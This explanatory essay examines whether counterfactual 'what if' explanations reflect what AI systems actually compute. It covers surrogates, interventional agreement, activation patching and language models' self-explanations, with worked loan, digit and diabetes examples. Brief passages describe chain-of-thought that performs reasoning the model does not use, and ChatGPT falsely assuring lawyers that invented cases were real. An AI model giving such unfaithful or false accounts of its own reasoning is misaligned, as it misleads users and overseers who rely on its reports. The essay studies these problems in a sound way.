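# Faithfulness of counterfactual explanations: does a "what if" control show what an AI system actually computes?

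## What a counterfactual explanation is and when it is faithful

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's output states what change to the input would have changed that output. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation could be that they would have been offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which proposed counterfactuals as a way to account for automated decisions under European data protection law. The explanation gives the applicant something to contest or act on without requiring them to understand the software's internals, which may involve millions of variables.

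Software can also present such an explanation as a control. The user changes an income figure, a step in the system's written reasoning or an internal variable, and sees how the predicted output changes. Anything a user can change in this way is called a lever. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the predicted output matches what the real system would produce after the same change.

The usual definition is a small optimisation problem. Write f for the system, x for the case as it stands and y′ for the output the person wanted. The counterfactual is the nearest altered case x′ that produces y′:

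x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

The function d measures how far the altered case x′ is from the original x. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues hold the trained network fixed and minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), raising the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target y′. The f in these formulas is the real system, and most problems with "what if" controls start when something else replaces it.

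The choice of d can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from college grades, entrance exam score and race, then asked what would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a college grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With a plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When they instead divided each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data and added up the absolute values, the nearest counterfactual lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grade average unchanged. Both counterfactuals are true of the network, but they give quite different impressions of what it relies on.

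The same experiment shows that a single counterfactual rules out little. For the two black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, which is evidence that the network's output depended on race. The nearest counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, but this isn't evidence that the output was independent of race, because a counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies between input and output.

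### The system and the world

Someone who asks "What if my income were higher?" may want to know whether the system's output would change if the income field held a larger number and every other field stayed the same. Or they may be asking about the world, where a higher income tends to bring other changes with it.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case where the answers differ. A lender approves applicants when their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If the balance stays fixed, the salary must rise to $100,000. But suppose people in this applicant's position save 30% of what they earn. Raising the salary to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000. The counterfactual explanation is correct about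 the lender's rule, but its $25,000 raise is two and a half times the $10,000 raise the applicant would need.

An explanation can also understate the change needed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2026 paper, has an example in which the lender looks at income minus expenditure. An applicant who falls short by 0.5 needs 0.5 more income if spending stays the same. If half of every extra pound goes on extra spending, the applicant needs 1.0 more, and the lender would again refuse someone who raised their income only by the 0.5 in the explanation.

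Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out the causal structure of the world, because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. They also want counterfactual explanations to help people check a file for mistakes, which requires knowing how the system's output would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. If a clerk mistyped the income, for example, correcting it does not alter the savings record. A counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be poor advice, because faithfulness concerns only how the system responds to changed inputs, not what else would change in the world if a person acted on the explanation.

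### Where a lever's response comes from

When a user pulls a lever, the new output on the screen can come from three places.

The tool can run the system again on the edited case. The response is then the system's own behaviour, and the remaining doubts are about the edit, such as whether the edited case could occur at all.

A "what if" control can get its answers from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogates, built to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a target, and warns that several incompatible surrogates may fit equally well. Many surrogates are local, meaning they approximate the system near one case. Wachter and colleagues object that such a model may be accurate for the current inputs and arbitrarily bad for others. The control changes the inputs, so the surrogate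 may be wrong about how the system would respond.

The response can also be generated text. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of writing to continue a passage, and it can answer questions about its own decisions as readily as any others. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, describe a clinician who asks a model why it rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk for heart disease. The model might answer that it would have predicted low risk at 110, but it generates this answer without rerunning the prediction with the lower number. Testing the answer requires giving the model the altered patient details in a fresh conversation, where the first prediction cannot affect the second.

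Critics use the word "theatre" for the second and third kinds of response when nothing connects them to the system. The display behaves like a working control, so users reasonably infer a connection that may not exist. Lawyers make a related complaint. *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (Price, 2025) reviews an article by Babic and Cohen that has "bait and switch" in its title. Price would accept less understanding in return for better performance in some settings, perhaps including much of medical AI, but not where procedural justice depends on knowing the reasons for a decision.

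Work on chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, shows that the charge of theatre needs checking case by case. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this text with the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer and position as it processes an input. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the activations long before the text gave any sign of it, and they call the remaining text performative. On hard questions that need several steps, they found evidence of genuine reasoning. The same two models produced both kinds of text, so the label "theatre" applies to particular responses rather than to a whole model. Similarly, a surrogate is not theatre, however simple it is, if it gives the system's answer after every edit a user can make.

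### Plausibility and faithfulness

How an explanation looks is little evidence of whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. In their example, a text generator trained on explanations written by humans learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training refers to how the system reached its decision, so there is no guarantee that its plausible explanations are faithful. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it.

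Asking people to rate explanations therefore does not measure faithfulness, because people who need an explanation do not already know how the system works. Testing whether explanations help people do their jobs does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what the system relied on.

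They also doubt that any explanation could be faithful without exception. An explanation simplifies the system, so critics can always find an input on which the two give different results. They would rather state how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. That seems right for "what if" controls, where users need to know which edits they can rely on.

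Researchers have not agreed on how to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results vary. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the edits and outputs it covers.

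### Two kinds of agreement: a loan example

The most common measure for a surrogate is how often it gives the same output as the system on ordinary cases. Jacovi and Goldberg use the established name, fidelity, but "factual agreement" is more descriptive. Factual agreement is the share of unedited cases x on which the surrogate g and the system f give the same output, so that g(x) = f(x). Interventional agreement is the share of edited cases on which they give the same output when the same edit e is applied to the input of both, so that g(e(x)) = f(e(x)). A surrogate can have perfect factual agreement and very low interventional agreement.

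Suppose a system approves a loan if income is at least 40, in thousands, and ignores everything else. In all the bank's past data, savings are exactly half of income. A surrogate fitted to these records approves a loan if savings are at least 20. On past data, an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 20 are the same condition, so factual agreement is 100%. A new applicant with an income of 36 and savings of 18 then tries the "what if" controls.

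| Edit | Income | Savings | System | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | refuses | refuses |
| Raise savings | 36 | 20 | refuses | approves |
| Raise income | 40 | 18 | approves | refuses |
| Raise both | 40 | 20 | approves | approves |

The surrogate predicts that adding 2,000 to savings alone will change the system's output and that raising income alone will not. In fact, the output changes when income is raised but not when savings are. The surrogate is right only about the edit that raises both, because only that edit keeps savings at half of income, as in the data used to fit the surrogate. Interventional agreement on these edits is one in three.

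If the pattern in the data also holds in the applicant's life, a real rise in income to 40 will bring savings of 20, and the system and the surrogate will both approve. Watching real applicants as their incomes grow therefore won't reveal the surrogate's mistake. The mistake appears when someone changes one input and leaves the others fixed, which these tools encourage people to do.

Interventional agreement depends heavily on which edits are tested. Suppose a tester tries incomes of 37, 38, 39 and 40 with savings left at 18, then savings of 19 and 20 with income left at 36. The system and the surrogate agree on four of the six edits, a score of 67%, because both still refuse after those small changes. The surrogate is wrong about the other two, which are the only edits that change either output. A score is much more informative if it counts only edits that change the output of the system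 or the surrogate.

Using factual agreement to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind much of the field's practice. The loan case is a counterexample, at least when "the same predictions" means the same predictions on past data. More records would not help if savings were half of income in every one. The income rule and the savings rule disagree on two of the three edits in the table, so any learned rule's error rates against the two must add up to at least two thirds. The learned rule is therefore wrong on at least a third of the edits when judged against one of them.

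Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They consider all the candidate systems that fit the observations, and the largest disagreement between any two of them under intervention. Any method that learns from observation alone has an expected error of at least half that disagreement on at least one candidate, however much data it has.

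They also show the effect in trained networks. Each image in their task holds three handwritten digits. The first selects one of the other two, and the label records whether the selected digit is five or more. In the training images, ink colour follows size, with large digits close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks departed from the shape-based rule on 26% of edits, because they had learned to use the colour. When one digit in ten was given a random colour, that error fell to 3% as the training set grew. For the bank, the equivalent would be including some past applicants whose savings were not half their income.

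### Intermediate steps

A lever is behaviourally faithful when it correctly predicts how the real system's output changes under the same edit. The surrogate's levers fail this test. Some explanations correctly predict the effect of every edit to the input but are still wrong about how the system gets from input to output.

Suppose the system with the income rule also has code that computes a "risk grade" from income, A for 40 and above and B below. The screen shows the grade beside the decision, but the decision code never reads it. A user would naturally think that income sets the grade and the grade sets the decision. That would make the grade a mediator, an intermediate result through which the input affects the output. Every past case fits this explanation, and so does every edit to income. For example, raising income from 36 to 40 changes the grade to A and the refusal to approval. But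 if income stays at 36 and someone changes the grade from B to A by hand, the explanation predicts approval and the system still refuses, because the decision doesn't depend on the grade.

This explanation lacks mechanistic faithfulness, a stronger property that requires the right intermediate steps, so that edits to those steps also have the predicted effects in the real system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from "explanatory" faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness checked only on ordinary inputs amounts to factual agreement, which is not enough for a lever. Explanatory faithfulness ties the steps of an explanation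 to the layers of a network, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) points out that layer boundaries need not coincide with units of computation that a person could understand.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns both demands into conditions that a developer can check. The first, which the paper calls nativeness, requires the displayed variable to be part of the computation that produces the output. The risk grade fails this condition. The second requires the change that the explanation predicts, before anyone runs the edited case, to be within a set tolerance of the change observed afterwards.

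Chain-of-thought raises the same issue on a larger scale. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, language models use their written steps as an external memory, storing intermediate results and reading them back, but they also use parallel pathways and shortcuts. A given written step may therefore play no part in the computation, and its wording does not show whether it does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) observes that a model's explanation of its own answer could pass every behavioural test even if the computation that produced the explanation never drew on the actual cause of the answer.

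### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The variables inside a neural network aren't labelled, so it takes some work to find out whether a value is a real mediator. A common first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activations. But a probe can read a property from a value that the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal values are i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second value and doesn't depend on the other two. A probe reads i + j from the first value without error, but editing that value doesn't change the output.

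Showing that a value can be read from a model takes different evidence from showing that the value controls the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from some activations establishes an association. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, that establishes an effect under the conditions tested. The claim that a different activation would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is a counterfactual, and it needs still stronger evidence. They find that researchers often describe evidence of an association in the language of effects or counterfactuals.

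Geiger and colleagues use the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, to get from reading to control. Suppose a trained network adds three numbers. The intervention can test the hypothesis that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z.

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the activation at L. If the hypothesis is right, this activation encodes 4 + 5 = 9.
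3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but put the saved activation in place of the one at L, and let the rest of the computation proceed.
4. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The stored sum is now 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the network does not use what is stored at L. In the same way, copying an approved applicant's grade into a refused applicant's file does not change the refusal.

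One match could be luck, so the experimenter repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs. If the network and the simple model match for every pair, and for every other intermediate variable in the simple model, then the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that intervening on a variable in the simple model has the same result as intervening on a specific, corresponding part of the network. The abstraction can have far fewer parts than the network, so a person may be able to understand it while it remains accurate.

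Trained networks rarely match on every pair. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a fuller statement of the theory, measures how close they come with interchange intervention accuracy, which is interventional agreement with the edit made to an intermediate variable. In the 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". It was right on 88.5% of test items, against 46% for an older type of network. They then ran swaps over all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples to test whether BERT computes the relation between matching phrases and uses it to reach the answer. Their analysis required swaps that should change the output, because swaps that shouldn't are uninformative, like the small income edits in the loan case. For nearly every phrase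 type, they found a location where the hypothesis held on a sizeable subset of examples. The subsets were much smaller for the older network. Probes had found information about the object phrases at almost every location tested, but the swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few.

Interventions can mislead too. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, by replacing the signals from everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that a circuit can score higher because it happens to work well with the replacement signals, without being closer to the mechanism the network uses without intervention.

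A false assumption is harder to catch when all the candidate explanations share it. Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks for their digit task in which one internal value encodes the pointer digit correctly on every ordinary image, but a separate pathway makes the selection, so setting the value by hand has no effect. Their auditing procedure chooses interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results, then discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. Here every candidate relied on the assumption that the value mattered, so there was no disagreement about it to test. In the widest setting, 97% of the audits that could set the value directly ended with a void certificate. Twenty interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the void certificates.

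## Counterfactuals computed on a simplified copy of a classifier

A classifier assigns each case to one of a few outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. Many tools explain a classifier by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour around one case and then computing counterfactuals from the surrogate. The best-known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear model. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an outcome. Both need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on systems whose internals are secret or unreadable.

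### From samples to a counterfactual

White and dAvila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, set out LIME's procedure for a case x in four steps.

1. Generate a large number of artificial cases.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record the probability it gives to each outcome.
3. Weight each artificial case by how close it is to x. At distance d the weight is √exp(−d²/w²), where the width w sets how quickly distant cases stop counting.
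4. Fit a linear model to the weighted cases. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME provides only the coefficients, but a user can easily turn them into a counterfactual. Suppose the linear model gives an applicant a score of 0.30, approval needs 0.50, and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02. The linear model then implies that another £10,000 would change the outcome.

LORE produces counterfactuals directly. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) generate the artificial cases with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best. The algorithm aims for equal numbers of cases with the same outcome as x and with a different one. The researchers then fit a decision tree to these cases and find the path that x follows through it. The counterfactuals are the paths to another outcome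 that require the fewest changed conditions. In their example, a classifier refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The applicant's path through the tree leads to refusal because they are 25 or under, have no job and want more than 5,000. Under the two counterfactuals, the applicant would get the loan if they were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if they worked as a clerk and owned a car.

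LORE's counterfactual rules agree with the tree by definition. If the applicant gets the clerk's job and the car, the tree will return a different outcome, but the classifier will do so only if the tree imitates it correctly at that point.

### Where the approximation breaks

Samplers often vary each input independently of the others. A surrogate fitted only to the bank's past records, where income and savings rise together, could not separate their effects. Independent samples include high incomes with low savings, and the classifier's outputs on those cases show which of the two matters. But many of the samples resemble no real applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The classifier was not trained on such cases, so its outputs may be erratic, and the surrogate has to fit them too. Sampling only realistic combinations avoids this, but then the surrogate again cannot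 separate the effects of income and savings.

The width of the neighbourhood matters just as much. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to reproduce the curve y = x sin x for x between −4 and 4, then fitted a straight line to the network's outputs. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best line is flat, and a "what if" control based on it would show that changing x has no effect. But the curve rises with a slope of about 1.4 near x = 1 and falls with a slope of about 2.8 near x = 3. A line fitted to a narrow range around either point would have roughly the right slope.

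A neighbourhood can also be too narrow. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that answers users' queries about decision trees, including trees fitted as surrogates. On a German credit dataset, their local trees had a fidelity of 95.2% but yielded a counterfactual rule for only 65% of the test cases. They attribute the missing rules to neighbourhoods that never reached the classifier's decision boundary, the line between one outcome and another. If every sample in a neighbourhood has the same outcome, a tree can match the classifier on all of them and still contain no information about how to change that outcome.

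Guidotti and colleagues make a similar criticism of LIME's random sampling, which ignores where the outcomes change. White and d'Avila Garcez add that LIME gives most weight to cases near x, while a counterfactual depends on the decision boundary. Their own system, CLEAR, selects about 200 artificial cases, balanced across outcomes, that range from x to just beyond the boundary. The results were worse when they used the cases nearest to x instead.

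A surrogate that fits well on average can still be badly wrong about the case a user cares about. White and d'Avila Garcez used an example from LIME's tutorial, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of explanations, the linear model's score differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. LIME shows users the coefficients but not this score, so they can't notice the error. In the income example above, an error of 0.1 in the starting score would change the implied raise by £5,000. If the linear model puts x on the wrong side of the boundary, any counterfactual computed from it is false.

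The samples are also random, so a user who asks the same question twice could be shown a different feature to change each time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's known weaknesses, and *ABLE* (2025) describes several variants of LIME that try to reduce such problems with better sampling.

### Why tools approximate at all

A tool that can query the classifier could search it directly for counterfactuals instead of using a surrogate. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that a surrogate that matches the classifier 99% of the time is still useless, and possibly misleading, for 1 prediction in 100, while a counterfactual found by searching the classifier is correct about the classifier by construction.

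The nearest counterfactual can be extremely hard to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys proven results on this problem. For a single decision tree or a simple linear classifier, an efficient algorithm exists, meaning its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For tree ensembles and neural networks built from ReLU units (the standard kind, which output zero for negative inputs), the problem is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

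Even a near-optimal counterfactual can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and others for ReLU networks: unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within a factor of roughly ln n of the closest one. Here n is the number of neurons, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes. For a network of 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7, so in bad cases an efficient algorithm could return a change about seven times larger than necessary.

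The 2026 paper's new theorems concern the weighted sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which adds the distance to a penalty for missing the target output. With yes-or-no inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, for any polynomial p, again unless P = NP. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, for ensembles of trees and for classifiers that copy the outcome of the most similar known cases. The factor applies to the whole sum, including the penalty, so the theorems don't show that the recommended change itself could be exponentially too large.

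These are worst-case results, mostly for inputs that take a few discrete values, and the theory for continuous inputs such as income is largely undeveloped. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of seeking the best one. That seems sensible, and it weakens the case for surrogates, because even when the nearest counterfactual is hard to find, checking whether a proposed one changes the outcome takes a single run of the classifier.

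A surrogate doesn't get around the hardness either. The search on a tree is exact, but it finds the nearest change for the tree, which may not be the nearest for the classifier unless the two match perfectly. State and colleagues compared REASONX, their tree-based search, with DiCE, a tool that searches among generated candidate cases, on census data about income. The average distance to the closest counterfactual was 0.065 for REASONX and 0.82 for the best of four DiCE settings. The shorter distance is an improvement only if REASONX's counterfactuals also change the classifier's output. DiCE returned a counterfactual for every case and REASONX for 96%.

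A better reason to want a surrogate is that people often want to know the pattern, and a counterfactual is a single point. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a satisfactory explanation should include a generalisation, for example that years of employment matter only for people with salaries below $34,000. A tree or a regression can express such a rule. It can also be used to answer questions about people whose details are only partly known, or to apply a condition such as "age cannot fall". REASONX supports both of these uses.

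### Making counterfactuals look realistic

Developers also use surrogates that imitate the data instead of the classifier. A direct search often returns a counterfactual that doesn't resemble any real case, so they add a model of the data to keep the search realistic.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show the difference with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They looked for changes to an image of a 9 that would make the network classify it as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, but the network classified it as a 7 with high confidence. Another method, REVISE, first trains a generative model to produce new images like those in the data, then searches only among images that this model can produce. It returned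 an image that looked much more like a 7.

Both images are correct counterfactuals, because the network classifies them as 7s. Altmeyer and colleagues object that the realism of the second image comes from the generative model, so the explanation no longer depends on the network alone. The generative model could produce the same convincing 7 for a network that has learned the shape poorly as for one that has learned it well, and a user would wrongly conclude that the first network had learned it well too.

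They call a counterfactual faithful if it is typical of what the classifier itself has learned about the target outcome. To measure this, they generate examples from the classifier. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly adjust the input to raise the classifier's score for the target outcome, adding a little more noise at each step. The measure is then

unfaithfulness(x′) = the average distance from x′ to these generated examples

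Implausibility is the average distance from x′ to real examples with the target outcome. This faithfulness differs from behavioural faithfulness, which both the near-invisible 7 and the convincing 7 have for the edit in question.

Their own method, ECCCo, uses no generative model. It looks for the x′ that minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ · distance from x + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · size of the prediction set

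The prediction loss is low when the classifier gives the target outcome. The energy is the negative of the classifier's raw score for that outcome, so minimising it moves x′ towards inputs that the classifier treats as typical. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build the prediction set, which lists every outcome that remains reasonable for a case at a chosen error rate. Keeping the set small moves the search away from inputs where the classifier is uncertain.

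The results for California house prices depend heavily on the classifier. The first classifier is an ordinary ensemble of neural networks, and the second is an ensemble also trained to generate realistic data. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
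| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ensemble also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ensemble also trained to generate data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble also trained to generate data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, REVISE gives the most realistic counterfactuals and ECCCo the least realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this correct, because an unrealistic counterfactual shows the user that the classifier has not learned what real cases look like. For the second ensemble, REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo, so using the generative model does not reduce faithfulness when the classifier has learned the data well. But a user who sees only REVISE's output can't tell which kind of classifier it came from.

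ECCCo's advantage is modest. On the ordinary ensemble, its unfaithfulness is about 9% lower than that of the method of Wachter and colleagues. On handwritten digits the advantage is tiny with a simple network (0.243 against 0.248 for REVISE), and there is none with a convolutional one. Part of the advantage arises because ECCCo minimises the same energy that the measure uses to generate its examples. The measure also needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't be used on classifiers such as decision trees.

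### What a fidelity score leaves out

Developers usually defend a surrogate by citing its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the classifier on actual cases. State and colleagues fitted a decision tree three questions deep to an XGBoost model, an ensemble of many trees that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The tree agreed with the model on 92.1% of held-out cases. Allowing five questions raised agreement to 94.8%, but it also raised the average number of counterfactual rules per person from 4.3 to 14.4.

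The 92.1% covers only unedited cases. To test whether a counterfactual rule holds, State and colleagues draw 10,000 points from the region the rule describes and run the original classifier on all of them. For one rule, the classifier's output matched the rule on 99.8% of the points. This is a form of interventional agreement, and it is far more useful to the person concerned than the tree's overall score. But it is still an average. The rule covers capital gains from $0 to about $4,243, and most of the points lie well inside this range. Someone with larger gains who makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule ends up at the edge of the range, where the tree and the classifier are most likely to differ. When a rule specifies a single point, REASONX tests that point with one query.

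A surrogate's fidelity can also drop sharply as a user changes an input. Eshbaugh trained a network on California homes in the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs within that range, but only 29% for the lowest-income tenth. A user who dragged an income slider down into that lowest tenth would see no sign that the answers had become much less reliable.

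High fidelity to a model is also weak evidence that a surrogate predicts real outcomes well. In Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance, a linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in a network's predicted costs. Measured against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model trained directly on the data 0.78. The surrogate was built to imitate the network, so its lower score doesn't make it unfaithful. But it missed whatever made the network better than a linear model, which may be what a user wants explained.

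Surrogates can be hard to spot. Image classifiers often come with heatmaps based on gradients, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The raw maps look grainy, so most popular methods smooth them. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note that a smoothed map is in effect the map of a different, smoother classifier. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the two classifiers' gradients, and estimate it from how much fine detail the smoothing removes or adds. For a standard image network, the estimated gap was 0.130 on their scale for the widely used Grad-CAM method and 0.017 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The estimate compares how much detail the maps contain, not where it is, so it could be zero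 for two maps that highlight different parts of an image.

They also found that changing the classifier can reduce the need for smoothing. When they replaced the ReLU units in a small network with smoother ones, the raw maps became about half as grainy and SmoothGrad's gap fell from 0.104 to 0.005.

All these errors are accidental, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose, and a high average score is no protection against that.

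### Equally accurate models with different counterfactuals

A counterfactual generated for one model may fail on another that is about as accurate. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tested this on two credit datasets by generating counterfactuals for one model and checking whether the same changes also led to approval under other models with similar error rates. On home-equity credit data, fewer than a fifth of the counterfactuals generated for a linear model also worked on random forests, while on the other dataset at least half did.

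A counterfactual is therefore specific to a particular model. Even if a surrogate predicts as well as the original, its counterfactuals may fail on the original. Similarly, an applicant who follows a bank's advice for a year may find that it no longer works because the bank has replaced its software.

Counterfactuals generated with a model of the data, as in REVISE, transferred to other models more often than the nearest counterfactuals did, but they required larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that with a perfect generative model the change is at most twice the smallest possible, and they expect the difference to be larger in practice. Their result is compatible with the argument of Altmeyer and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict. Realistic counterfactuals still work when the model changes because they depend more on the data and less on the quirks of one model. They therefore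 give an applicant better advice, but describe the system that refused the application less accurately.

Some researchers build this preference into their scores. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures the "fidelity" of an image counterfactual by whether it also changes the output of a retrained copy of the classifier. The near-invisible change from 9 to 7 would probably fail this test, although it really does change the output of the network that Altmeyer and colleagues tested, which is rather alarming.

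### Measuring the error at one case

The best defence of surrogates is that a tool can measure how wrong they are near the case being explained and tell the user. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does this by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's on 50,000 artificial cases within a set distance of that case. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a check for rules: the tester edits cases to break a rule and counts how often the classifier's output changes.

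CLEAR measures the error in the counterfactual itself. For each input, it finds the true flip point by moving the value away from x in small steps, holding the other inputs fixed, until the classifier's outcome changes. It then fits a regression that must pass through x, uses it to estimate the same flip point, and reports the difference. Across five datasets, White and dAvila Garcez found that CLEAR's regressions were on average over 40% more faithful than LIME's by this kind of measure.

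In one example, a network gives a patient a 72% probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose is 0.24 on a standardised scale.

| Input | Patient's value | True flip point | Regression's flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | −0.72 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | −0.73 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.74 |

The regression understates the necessary change every time. If a user lowered glucose to −0.72, the regression's diagnosis would change but the network's would not. A report that prints both columns shows this error, and a user can still learn from the regression which inputs matter most and how they interact.

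But CLEAR finds the true flip points by running the network before it measures its error. A "what if" control might as well display those points and use the regression only to describe the general pattern. The regression is most tempting to use for edits that haven't been run through the network, such as changing glucose and body mass index together by amounts the user chooses, but its error on those edits is unknown until the tool runs the network.

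## Counterfactuals a language model states about itself

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. As in the earlier example of the clinician and the heart patient, the model writes its reply as new text, without running the altered case. Researchers call this kind of reply a self-generated counterfactual.

### Whether the reply is an explanation

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's explanation of its own output cannot reflect the mechanism that produced it. When a user asks the model to explain an earlier output, the model writes the explanation in a new run. To explain the mechanism, it would have to draw on facts about the first run, such as the parameters or activations involved, and Sarkar holds that it has no access to these facts. Asking for the output and the explanation in a single prompt may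 change the answer, but it doesn't connect the explanation to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. When users ask a chatbot to explain an answer, Sarkar wants it to give a disclaimer that it cannot explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against the answer, which he thinks can help users to think critically.

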